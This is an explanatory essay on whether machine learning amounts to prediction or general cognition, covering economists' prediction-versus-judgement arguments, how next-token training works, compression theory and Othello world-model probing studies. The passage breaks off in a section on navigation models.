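# Is machine learning prediction or general cognition, and can it replace human judgement?

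## The dispute and the background it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots, machine translation and software that reads medical scans all use it. People who study it disagree about what sort of ability it produces, and so about which parts of human thinking it could take over.

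Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), economists at the University of Toronto, argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning is an advance in one aspect of intelligence, prediction, rather than in the kind of general intelligence that could replace all human thought. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of using information one has to fill in information one lacks. The missing information may be about the future (whether a borrower will repay) or the present (whether a scan shows a tumour). The rival view is that a system good enough at prediction would need general cognition, the ability to handle a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and that judgement would come with it.

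### Prediction as one ingredient of a decision

Put in steps, the economists' argument runs:

1. Machine learning is a prediction technology.
2. A decision needs judgement as well as prediction.
3. Machine learning does not supply judgement.
4. Therefore machine learning complements human judgement and does not replace it.

Economists call two things complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises the value of the other. For example, cheaper petrol makes a car more valuable.

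Radiology shows why a decision needs more than a prediction. If software reads a scan and gives a probability of cancer, someone still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify a biopsy. The answer depends on how bad an unneeded biopsy or a missed tumour would be, and on the patient's characteristics and wishes. Agrawal and colleagues also list the 29 tasks into which a US occupational database divides the radiologist's job, and count two that image recognition directly affects, though the count leaves out how much of the working day those two tasks fill. Six years later, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) kept the same distinction for far more capable systems: prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes, and judgement assigns values to their consequences.

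Another economist, Andrea Prat, argues most bluntly that machine learning does not supply judgement. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, Prat (2019) calls judgement a different kind of problem, one that "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". His example is university admissions. An admissions office can train a model on past students' records and get a fair prediction of an applicant's grades. But nobody knows how admitting people with high grades affects the university in the long run, since its reputation and finances depend on what its graduates go on to become. The example shows that the relevant data are scarce and slow to arrive, which is a weaker claim than that no data could ever help.

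The four steps simplify the argument of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who are more cautious and use the word "ambiguous" in their paper's subtitle. They expect machines to erode the value of a job's core skill when that skill is prediction. London taxi drivers, for example, used to spend two to four years learning every address in the city and the shortest routes between them, and route-finding apps now give that knowledge to any driver with a phone. Agrawal and colleagues also describe machines taking over whole decisions. In 2016 the mining company Rio Tinto deployed dozens of self-driving trucks at remote iron-ore sites in Australia, once software could predict road hazards well enough. For vehicles on public roads, engineers record what human drivers see and do over millions of kilometres, and the model learns to predict what a human would do next. Because the model predicts the driver's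 choice itself, a person no longer needs to exercise separate judgement at the wheel.

Their theoretical results are similarly conditional. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) finds in a formal model that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. In their later model, from *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, tools that carry out a task may or may not complement judgement, depending on the type of tool.

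Goldfarb has since conceded more in a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*. He said he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and he agreed that, with enough data, one can in principle learn to predict judgement. He credited this idea to Prat, though Prat argues the reverse in a printed comment. Goldfarb added that there may never be enough data on certain judgements, that tastes change, and that nobody observes what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. On this account, whether machine learning can supply judgement depends partly on the data, so the answer could differ from one kind of decision to the next.

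### From good prediction to general cognition

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Predicting well enough requires general cognition.
2. General cognition includes judgement.
3. Therefore machines can replace human judgement.

The argument also assumes, usually without its defenders saying so, that training can produce a machine that predicts well enough. Its conclusion is only about ability. A machine might be able to do everything a judge does and still have no legal authority to do it.

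Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, defends the first of these premises and goes further, proposing that prediction and intelligence are the same thing. In 2015 his team at Google Research began working on the models that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. He recalls in the book's introduction that everyone in the field expected such models to stay mediocre, because doing the task properly would have meant solving general intelligence. For example, a system needs a couple of facts and some arithmetic to finish a sentence that gives the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies. But in 2021 LaMDA, a next-word predictor that was very large for its time, could hold an interesting if imperfect conversation.

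He does not go on to argue that machines can replace human judgement. He comes closest when he remarks that almost any test expressible in language, including tests of moral judgement, could be written as a next-word question, but he immediately adds that the moral tests involve a degree of subjectivity. Anyone who argues that machines can replace human judgement must separately defend the step from general cognition to judgement.

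### How a model learns

Both arguments turn on what training does, and a spam filter is small enough to show all of it. Give the filter a list of words, and attach to each word a number, its weight. These adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. To score a message, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it to get a total, s, and converts the total into a probability that the message is spam:

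p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive totals bring it close to 1, large negative ones close to 0.

At the start every weight is zero, so every message scores 0.5. The first training message contains "claim" and "prize", and a person has marked it as spam. The error measures how far the output fell from the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, here −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Training then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For this filter, that means subtracting p from the right answer (1 for spam, 0 for genuine), multiplying the result by a step size, and adding the product to the weight of every listed word in the message. With a step size of 1, which is larger than an engineer would normally use but keeps the sums easy, both weights rise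 to 0.5. The same message would now score 0.73, with an error of 0.31.

The next message is a genuine one about a prize committee. The filter scores it at 0.62 because of the weight on "prize". The right answer is 0, so the weight of "prize" drops by 0.62, to about −0.12, while the weight of "claim" stays at 0.5. After two messages, "claim" already raises the spam score more than "prize" does. After many thousands, the weights settle where the average error is low, and engineers test the filter on messages they kept out of training. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

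The filter also illustrates the economists' distinction. If it outputs 0.9 for a message, whether that is high enough to hide the message depends on how much worse it is to lose a genuine message than to read a junk one, and the user or the engineer has to decide that.

A large language model is trained with the same loop on a far greater scale. It has billions of parameters, and nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the answers. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower that error, then continues with the next example. This is called next-token prediction, and its long first phase, on an enormous body of text, is called pretraining. To write,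 the model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Next comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its outputs, or on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers often use the ratings indirectly, by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Training on ratings or checked outcomes aims for a higher score rather than a match with existing text, so calling a chatbot a next-word predictor describes only part of how it was trained.

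### What training aims at and what it produces

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. The mechanism is how the finished model turns inputs into outputs. Engineers choose the objective but don't write the mechanism themselves. Two spam filters trained on the same messages with the same objective can have quite different mechanisms. One adds up word weights, while a larger network might respond to a stranger asking for money.

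The blogger Scott Alexander uses this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that next-token prediction shaped the model but doesn't describe its internal steps, just as evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. His evidence is a study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to keep track of how far along the line it is. A separate internal signal for each possible position would use too much capacity, and one signal that grew with the count would be too coarse. The researchers found that the model uses a compromise between the two. It represents the position along a spiral curve in six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by an operation that amounts to rotating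 one curve against another.

Nobody would have guessed that from the objective alone. But counting characters is a narrow skill, and the result is not evidence that the model has general cognition. Alexander goes further and says that the inside of a language model probably looks, in the abstract, like a world model. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which the system uses to produce its outputs. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that he suspects something similar but knew of no rigorous work on it.

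The distinction rules out a quick argument on each side of the dispute. A model trained to reduce prediction error may still contain more than prediction in some thin sense. A correct prediction also doesn't show that a general mind produced it. As Agüera y Arcas points out in his online introduction, a trivial program that counts which words follow which can complete "Once upon a".

### Three senses of judgement

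The word "judgement" covers three different things in this debate:

- Judgement of payoffs is working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation.
- Judgement of cases is assessing a particular case, such as a patient, an applicant or a lawsuit, and reaching a verdict.
- Responsible judgement is reaching a verdict as someone who is committed to its being right and can be held to account for it.

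At a bail hearing, the judge weighs the harm of jailing someone who would have come back to court against the harm of releasing someone who flees or commits a crime. She reads the defendant's file and decides. She is accountable for the decision because American law requires a human judge to make it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgement" to mean judgement of payoffs, while someone who claims that a machine has better judgement than a doctor usually means judgement of cases. The two arguments contradict each other only where they use the word in the same sense, so both could be right. Assessing each premise therefore partly involves working out which kind of judgement it concerns.

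| Question | Premise that it tests |
|---|---|
| What counts as prediction? | Machine learning is a prediction technology. |
| Does predicting well require understanding? | Predicting well enough requires general cognition. |
| What do past data leave open? | Training can produce a machine that predicts well enough (the unstated premise). |
| What is general cognition, and how do present systems measure up? | Predicting well enough requires general cognition; here the test is whether systems trained on prediction have it. |
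| What do human teaching and feedback add? | Machine learning does not supply judgement; the judgement in a model may come from the people who trained it. |
| Can a machine work out what matters? | A decision needs judgement as well as prediction, and machine learning does not supply it (judgement of payoffs). |
| How do machines compare with people in assessing cases? | Machine learning does not supply judgement (judgement of cases). |
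| Can a machine commit itself to a verdict and answer for it? | General cognition includes judgement (responsible judgement). |
| What follows for human judgement? | The conclusions of both arguments. |

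## What counts as prediction

In everyday speech, a prediction is a claim about the future. Economists use the word more broadly when they call machine learning a prediction technology. People who call a chatbot a next-word predictor are usually describing how its developers trained it. Whether "prediction" implies a limit on what machines can do depends on which of these meanings the speaker intends.

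### Three senses of the word

In everyday use, prediction means forecasting. For example, a lender estimates whether a borrower will repay and learns within a few years whether the estimate was right.

In the economists' sense, prediction means filling in missing information, which includes forecasting. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues define it as the ability to "take known information to generate new information". The new information may be a category, so classification counts as prediction too. When software names a face in a photograph, for example, the photograph is the known information and the name is the new information.

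Next-token prediction is a training objective in which every guess has a right answer, the token that came next in the text. When the finished model writes a reply to a customer, there is no true reply to check it against, then or later. "Prediction" therefore describes the model's writing only loosely, although it describes the training exactly.

Guessing the next piece of a text has little to do with the future. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon reported tests in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the right letter after each mistake. In one passage the person got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon also ran the test backwards, so that the person saw the end of a passage and guessed the letter before it. This felt much harder, but the scores were only slightly lower, with 66 of 101 letters right at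 the first guess, compared with 70 of 101 going forwards. In both directions, the person was guessing hidden letters that were already on the page.

### What next-token training rewards

The usual measure of error for a language model is the cross-entropy loss. For one position in a text it is

L = −Σ q(w) ln p(w)

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, p(w) is the probability that the model gave to that word, and q(w) is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for all the others. Every term but one disappears, which leaves L = −ln p(actual word), the same measure of error as for the spam filter.

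*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example in which a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word after "So long and thanks for". If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.04, the loss would have been 3.22. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual word approaches zero, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong.

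Over many examples, this rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities. Suppose a phrase continues with "all" four times in five and with "the" one time in five. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. One that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a tiny loss when the word is "all" but a large one when it is "the", and averages 0.93. One that gives each word 0.5 averages 0.69. The true frequencies give the lowest average loss possible for a model that is given only that phrase.

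This floor is the entropy of the text, which measures how much uncertainty remains for the best possible predictor. Shannon measured it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. He estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit per letter for someone who takes account of the preceding hundred letters or so. More context lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. The best guess with no preceding letters is a space, which is right about 18% of the time, while Shannon's guesser, given a hundred letters, was right on the first try in 80 cases out of 100. The floor depends on the text and on how much of it the predictor can see, so it applies to people as much as to machines.

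### Turning tasks into prediction problems

Most work doesn't look like guessing missing information. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) expected people to treat more of it that way as prediction became cheaper. They compared this to photography, which relied on film and chemicals until computers made arithmetic cheap. Engineers then used arithmetic to produce pictures, although nobody had thought of photography as an arithmetic problem.

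Driving was their main example. Programmers used to control autonomous vehicles with rules, such as slowing down if an object approaches. That worked in warehouses and factories, where programmers could list the situations in advance, but the list for a city street would have been almost endless. Engineers then replaced the rules with a model trained on recorded human driving to predict what a human driver would do.

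The idea of modelling a person's choices is older than that. In 1987 the economist John Rust built a statistical model of the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Agrawal and colleagues note that such a model could replace Zurcher's predictions of when buses would break down. The table gives more examples from their paper and, in the last row, one from Jurafsky and Martin.

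| Task | What the system has | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering email | The incoming message | Replies that the user might send |
| Translation | A passage in one language | How a person would translate it |
| Recruitment | CVs, letters and interview transcripts | Which applicants will do best in the job |
| Tax advice | The facts of a case and past rulings | How a court would classify the income |
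| Judging the tone of a sentence | The sentence, then "The sentiment is" | Whether "positive" or "negative" is the likelier next word |

Google's Smart Reply suggests three short answers to an email, and the user chooses whether to send one. Within weeks of becoming a default setting in 2018, it produced 10% of all replies sent from Gmail. A recruitment system predicts a fact about the world, such as how well someone will do. In translation and driving, the system predicts what a person would write or do, so an accurate prediction can serve as the translation or driving decision itself.

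Programming came next, because a program is text and developers could apply next-token training to it without changing the objective. Goldfarb admitted in his 2026 interview with Justified Posteriors that he hadn't expected this so soon. *Prediction Machines*, the 2018 book he wrote with Agrawal and Gans, covered machine translation but little else about language. His examples of disruption were driving and radiology, where change came more slowly than he expected.

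He also thinks the book emphasised the wrong ideas. It argued that AI lowers the cost of prediction, that people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap, and that data and judgement gain value as complements to prediction. For several years he and his co-authors concentrated on the first and last of these ideas, and advised firms to look for prediction problems in their business. He now says that the unexpected uses were perhaps the biggest of the three, and that people no longer think about using AI in terms of finding prediction problems. He has kept the label "prediction", though, and said that the underlying technology is still computational statistics.

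Both claims can be true. Statistical training does produce these systems, but knowing this did not help a leading advocate of the label foresee which tasks they would soon perform. He underestimated how soon they would handle language and code, and overestimated their progress in driving.

### The triviality objection

Any task whose result someone can record, such as an essay, a diagnosis or a sequence of steering movements, is a prediction task. A system that predicts accurately enough what a competent person would produce has in effect done the task. Saying that a system only predicts therefore doesn't rule out its doing any of these tasks.

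Readers raised a version of this objection in comments on the 2016 post by Agrawal and colleagues. One argued that if software can predict what people would conclude about an ethical question, it can adopt that conclusion, just as the car adopts the human driver's choice. Another replied that predicting the state of the world complements judgement, while predicting what people do replaces it. Agrawal and colleagues had conceded in the post that some judgement tasks would become a series of predictions.

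Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about language without treating it as a problem. They write that almost any language task can be framed as word prediction if one thinks about it the right way. For example, a model can answer "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" by predicting the words that follow the question. "Charles" should be a likely next word, and "Darwin" a likely one after that.

Predicting what a competent person writes can also take more knowledge than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* compares a doctor who writes up a case with a system that has to predict the write-up. The doctor sees that a patient with a cough has developed a fever and notes it down, but the system has to work out that a fever is coming. The example shows how hard the task can be, not how well any system does it.

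The economists' own comparison with arithmetic is a reason not to treat the label "prediction" as a limit on what machine learning can do. At one level of description, a digital camera and a music player do nothing but arithmetic, yet they take pictures and play songs. But calling a task prediction doesn't show that anyone can build a good predictor for it. Picking next week's lottery numbers is also a prediction task, and a fall in the price of prediction won't help with it.

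### What a predictor needs

The best reply to the objection is that a user can learn from the label what a system depends on, even if not which tasks are out of its reach. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) make this reply to managers in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, arguing that tools that write and draw still depend on relevant data and on people with the judgement to use them well. A predictor needs data that bear on the case. It also needs a stable process, so that whatever linked the known to the unknown in its examples still links them when someone uses it. Finally, it needs a target, something that counts as the right answer.

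Self-driving vehicles illustrate these needs. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues reported that cars on public roads still required some human supervision because of "edge cases", rare situations for which training had not prepared the software. The driverless trucks at Rio Tinto's remote mines met far fewer of them. Asking about data and stability could have shown which system would work first, but the label "prediction" could not, because prediction was the core of both. By 2026 Goldfarb described self-driving cars as better than human drivers, though not perfect. Engineers seem to have been able to reduce the shortage of data on edge cases, at least on the roads where such cars run.

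All this assumes a system that learned from a fixed set of examples. Many current systems can also look things up while they work, and an example from the interview with Justified Posteriors helps show what that changes. Seth Benzell, one of the hosts, described a place where, in past data, a street full of umbrellas means rain. Then protesters in Hong Kong start to carry umbrellas as a symbol. A system trained only on the past data would infer that it is raining, so the automatic sprinkler would stay off and the plants would die. Goldfarb called this a plain failure of prediction. Benzell's co-host, Andrey Fradkin, rejected the example because it assumes a model that must answer at once from what it learned in training. A model that can reason and use the internet would check a weather service or the news, and he thought it would already do better than many people. Benzell replied with a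 case in which a new government has taken over the weather service and the service should no longer be trusted.

This was a conversation, not an experiment, but it shows what the system still needs. It no longer needs past examples of umbrella protests, but it must have learned from somewhere how to tell when its first guess is unreliable and which sources to trust. It can cope if umbrellas stop indicating rain, provided that weather services keep reporting truthfully, so it now relies on the stability of the weather services instead of the umbrellas. The target still comes from a person, because the system checks for rain on behalf of somebody who wants the plants to live. Goldfarb added that deciding how much effort to spend on getting the answer right is a matter of judgement, and Fradkin replied that the model might already have that judgement.

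The reply therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The claim that a system has no data on a question is much harder to establish if the system can search, because the claim must then cover everything the system can reach as well as its training set.

### Four hard examples

Early chess programs are one hard case for the definition. Agrawal and colleagues say that the rule-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s, which came to play very good chess, was not prediction technology. Such a program searches through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for several turns. It then scores the resulting positions with a formula and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's best play. But Agrawal and colleagues define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and the program does this when it uses the position and the rules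 to find a good move. To exclude it, they must also require that the system learned from data. A chess program can combine search with a network trained on past games that estimates who is winning in each position. Under the narrower definition, only the network's part of the work is prediction.

A calculator raises the same difficulty more clearly. Someone who doesn't know what 17 times 24 is types it in and gets 408. The calculator has supplied missing information, but without using examples or dealing with uncertainty. If that is prediction, so is what every computer program does, and the economists could no longer distinguish a fall in the price of prediction from a fall in the price of arithmetic. A language model given the same problem also produces 408, but it does so by assigning probabilities to tokens. People therefore call its answer a prediction, even if the model has learned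 a sound method of multiplication and is using it. They are applying the label because of where the ability came from, which leaves open what the ability is.

The economists' definition is most natural when applied to a doctor's diagnosis. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* describes hypothetical software that reports on a mass in a patient's liver: a 66.6% chance that it is benign, 33.3% that it is malignant and 0.1% that it isn't real. The software uses a scan and the patient's details to fill in a fact about the present. The difficulty is that "predicting the diagnosis" can mean predicting what radiologists wrote or what a biopsy would show. A model that learns from radiologists' reports will reproduce their mistakes, while one that learns from biopsy results can in principle correct them. The economists' 2016 post also counts it as prediction to say what would happen under treatment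 A or treatment B. That requires knowing what the treatments cause, which past records may not reveal.

Writing a mathematical proof fits the idea of prediction least well. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on chance, and one theorem may have many valid proofs. For a theorem that nobody has yet proved, no data show "what a competent mathematician would write". An attempt succeeds if each step follows from the ones before, and a program can check this if the proof is in a suitable formal language. A language model may still write the proof one token at a time, with skills it learned by predicting existing proofs. But its developers can also train it on whether its proofs pass the check, an objective that doesn't require matching anyone's text.

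### What the label rules out

If "prediction" means an ability that came from statistical learning, a system that predicts can't be certain when the available information leaves the outcome open. Even a perfect predictor of English text would guess some letters wrong. The system also can't perform well, except by luck, when nothing it has learned or can look up is relevant to the case. And when its outputs are probable answers, somebody has to decide how to handle the wrong ones. Blue J Legal, the company behind the tax software in the table, claimed 90% accuracy, and a lawyer still made the final decision.

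Calling machine learning prediction does not rule out any kind of task in advance. In an extract from *Prediction Machines* in Outlook Business, the three economists wrote that "Prediction does not get us HAL", the thinking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That was a reasonable description of the systems they knew, but it doesn't follow from the fact that those systems predict. The same economists were more careful in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. They took no position on whether prediction technologies mimic the core of human intelligence, and they separated judgement from prediction with the further assumption that working out payoffs requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem". Even if their first premise is true and machine learning is a prediction technology, it could still replace human judgement if that assumption is false.

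## Whether predicting well requires understanding

A system that only predicts might still have to understand a great deal to predict well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it built the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, has made the best-known argument for this. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast interview, he imagined a system that has read a mystery novel up to the last page and must predict the next word, which is the name of the criminal the detective is about to reveal. An attentive reader can narrow the name down to two or three suspects, and Sutskever argued that nobody could do this without going deep into the meaning of the book. He concluded that a network that predicts the name well must have understood something important about the novel.

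### The argument from text to understanding

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text reflects the world that produced it.
2. The best possible predictor of text must capture that world.
3. Training moves a model towards the best possible predictor.
4. Therefore trained models come to understand the world.

Sutskever called his version intuitive and admitted that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word. To test the conclusion, we need a definition. Here, a system understands a subject to the extent that it has a world model of the subject, uses that model to produce its outputs, and can apply it to questions unlike those it was trained on. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't depend on conscious experience.

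Sutskever defended the first premise in a public conversation with the head of the chip maker NVIDIA in March 2023 (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described text as a projection of the world. He argued that a network that has only read text can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, because what people see slowly finds its way into what they write. People hear about a billion words in a lifetime, so they need eyes to learn about colour, but a network that reads trillions can get much of the same information from text. He did not want to set a sharp limit on what text can teach. Agüera y Arcas, who equates prediction with intelligence, told MIT's Poggio Lab that models would learn about three-dimensional space better from video, and with far less exposure if they could crawl around like a baby.

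Text also contains lies, mistakes and fiction. The novelist may have picked the least plausible culprit to surprise the reader, so predicting the name partly means predicting what the novelist would choose. On a forum full of medical myths, the best prediction of a post is often another myth. A perfect predictor of all text would need information about what different people believe, and about the facts wherever they influence what people write. So the first premise is true, but the world that text reflects includes its writers and their errors.

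### Prediction as compression

The second premise has a mathematical version from the study of file compression. A lossless compressor turns data into a shorter code from which a computer can recover the original exactly. Arithmetic coding can turn any model that gives probabilities for the next symbol into such a compressor.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI". The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, and the encoder keeps that symbol's share, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the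 last symbol, the encoder outputs a binary number inside the final interval. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the string.

The width of the last interval is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂(width) bits. The code length for a text of n symbols is therefore roughly

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

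where each p is the model's probability for the actual symbol, given those before it. This is the training loss of a language model, added up over the text and measured in bits. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

Compression seems to require understanding because shortening data means finding the regularities behind it. For example, someone who knows the latitude, the length of the year and the tilt of the Earth's axis can replace most of a list of ten thousand sunrise times with a formula.

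In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit with an ideal predictor that combines every predictor anyone could write as a computer program. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so short programs count for more. If S(x) is the probability that the combination gives to a sequence x, and q(x) the probability that a single program gives to it, then for every program

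−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The total loss of Solomonoff's ideal predictor exceeds that of any given program by at most the program's length in bits. If a million-bit program describes exactly how some data arise, the predictor loses at most a million bits more than that program, however long the sequence becomes, so its average disadvantage per symbol shrinks towards zero.

This supports the second premise for an ideal predictor, with two qualifications. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's calculation, because it ranges over infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. And the bound applies only to predictions. If two programs always make the same predictions, the data cannot show which one describes the world correctly, and Solomonoff's method gives more weight to the shorter one.

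Some researchers have used compression as a practical test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 proposal for text-compression tests and to a prize that Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, launched in 2006 for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. *Know Your Limits* (2025) states that large language models are now by far the most effective compressors of language.

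Delétang and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech. It reduced Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 23.0% for the best standard program. It reduced the photographs to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format, and the speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC audio format. (The abstract gives Chinchilla's results for photographs and speech as 43.4% and 16.4%, which lead to the same ranking.) Smaller models trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the photographs.

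Chinchilla had evidently learned something about finding patterns in general. But neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a compressor can use this without recognising what a photograph shows. When the researchers gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a picture and had it complete them, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than an ordinary compression program's. The scores also leave out the model's size. Including Chinchilla would make the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original data. Solomonoff's bound counts the length of the program, so results that leave out the model's size give only limited support to the idea that the model has found a compact description of the world.

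### What a model gains by finding the culprit

The third premise is about the predictors that companies train rather than ideal ones. How strongly does training reward a model for following the plot of a detective novel?

Suppose that predicting one token in 10,000 depends on knowing the culprit, and that understanding the plot raises the probability a model gives the right name from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats, or about 0.01% if the average loss is 2 nats per token. Two models could have almost the same average loss even if only one follows plots, so a low average loss is weak evidence that a model understands them.

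The model may also find a shortcut, a rule that usually gives the right answer without tracking what makes that answer right. For example, the culprit in many mysteries is a helpful minor character whom nobody suspects. The training data may contain reviews that give away the ending. If shortcuts like these raise the probability of the culprit's name from 0.1 to 0.5, they provide 73% of the possible improvement. Following the clues then reduces the loss by only about 0.00006 nats per token.

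Training can still pick up gains this small. As with the spam filter, the size of each correction depends on the gap between the right answer and the predicted probability. If the right name has a probability of 0.1, the gap is 0.9, as large as for any other word predicted that badly. These corrections are less frequent because such tokens are rare, but a trillion tokens of text would still contain a hundred million of them.

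Measured as compression, a saving of 0.00022 nats per token adds up to about 40 megabytes over a trillion tokens. Under Solomonoff induction, a program for following plots would be worth including if it took up less space than that, because the total description would be shorter. But actual training doesn't search through all programs, so it may never find a skill that would be worth learning.

The corrections also have to push in a consistent direction. Keeping track of who knows what helps with predicting novels, news reports and emails, while a trick that identifies the murderer in one book doesn't help with other texts. Sutskever described an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one unit had come to track whether the review was positive or negative. Nobody had labelled the reviews, but tracking a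 reviewer's opinion is widely useful for prediction because it affects many of the words that follow.

The arithmetic therefore leaves the third premise open. Training rewards understanding a little, but it also rewards shortcuts that reduce the need for understanding. Researchers have to examine a particular model to find out which it has learned.

### A board inside the network

The most thorough tests have used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves. The model never saw the rules or a board, and each playable square was just one of 60 words in its vocabulary.

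After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At its best, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the model was untrained.

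A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. Compared with the moves that were legal on that board, the model's list had an average of 2.7 errors without the alteration and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The model had built a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves.

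Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The model recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A much simpler probe, trained to classify discs this way, read up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

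They also found signs of a shortcut. In the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier stage of its processing than the full board, possibly because few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves. But changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

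But the training data make a large difference. Li and colleagues had trained a second copy of their model on games from human championships. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) compared the two copies by replacing some of each model's moves with other legal ones and letting it play on.

| | Model trained on random games | Model trained on championship games |
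|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 20 million | About 112,000 |
| Illegal first choices | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares that the best probe got wrong | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Play after someone replaces its moves | Nearly perfect | Fails immediately |

The two models had the same design and training objective, so their results show that next-token training can produce a coherent world model from one body of data and fail to do so from another about the same game. The championship model was trained on far fewer games, all of which reflected the habits of strong players, so it is unclear from this comparison whether quantity or variety mattered more.

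### Street maps and orbits

Vafa and colleagues built their detour test for a different problem, navigating Manhattan. They trained language models on taxi journeys written as sequences of turns, then asked them for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. The models almost always produced turns that were possible on the real streets.

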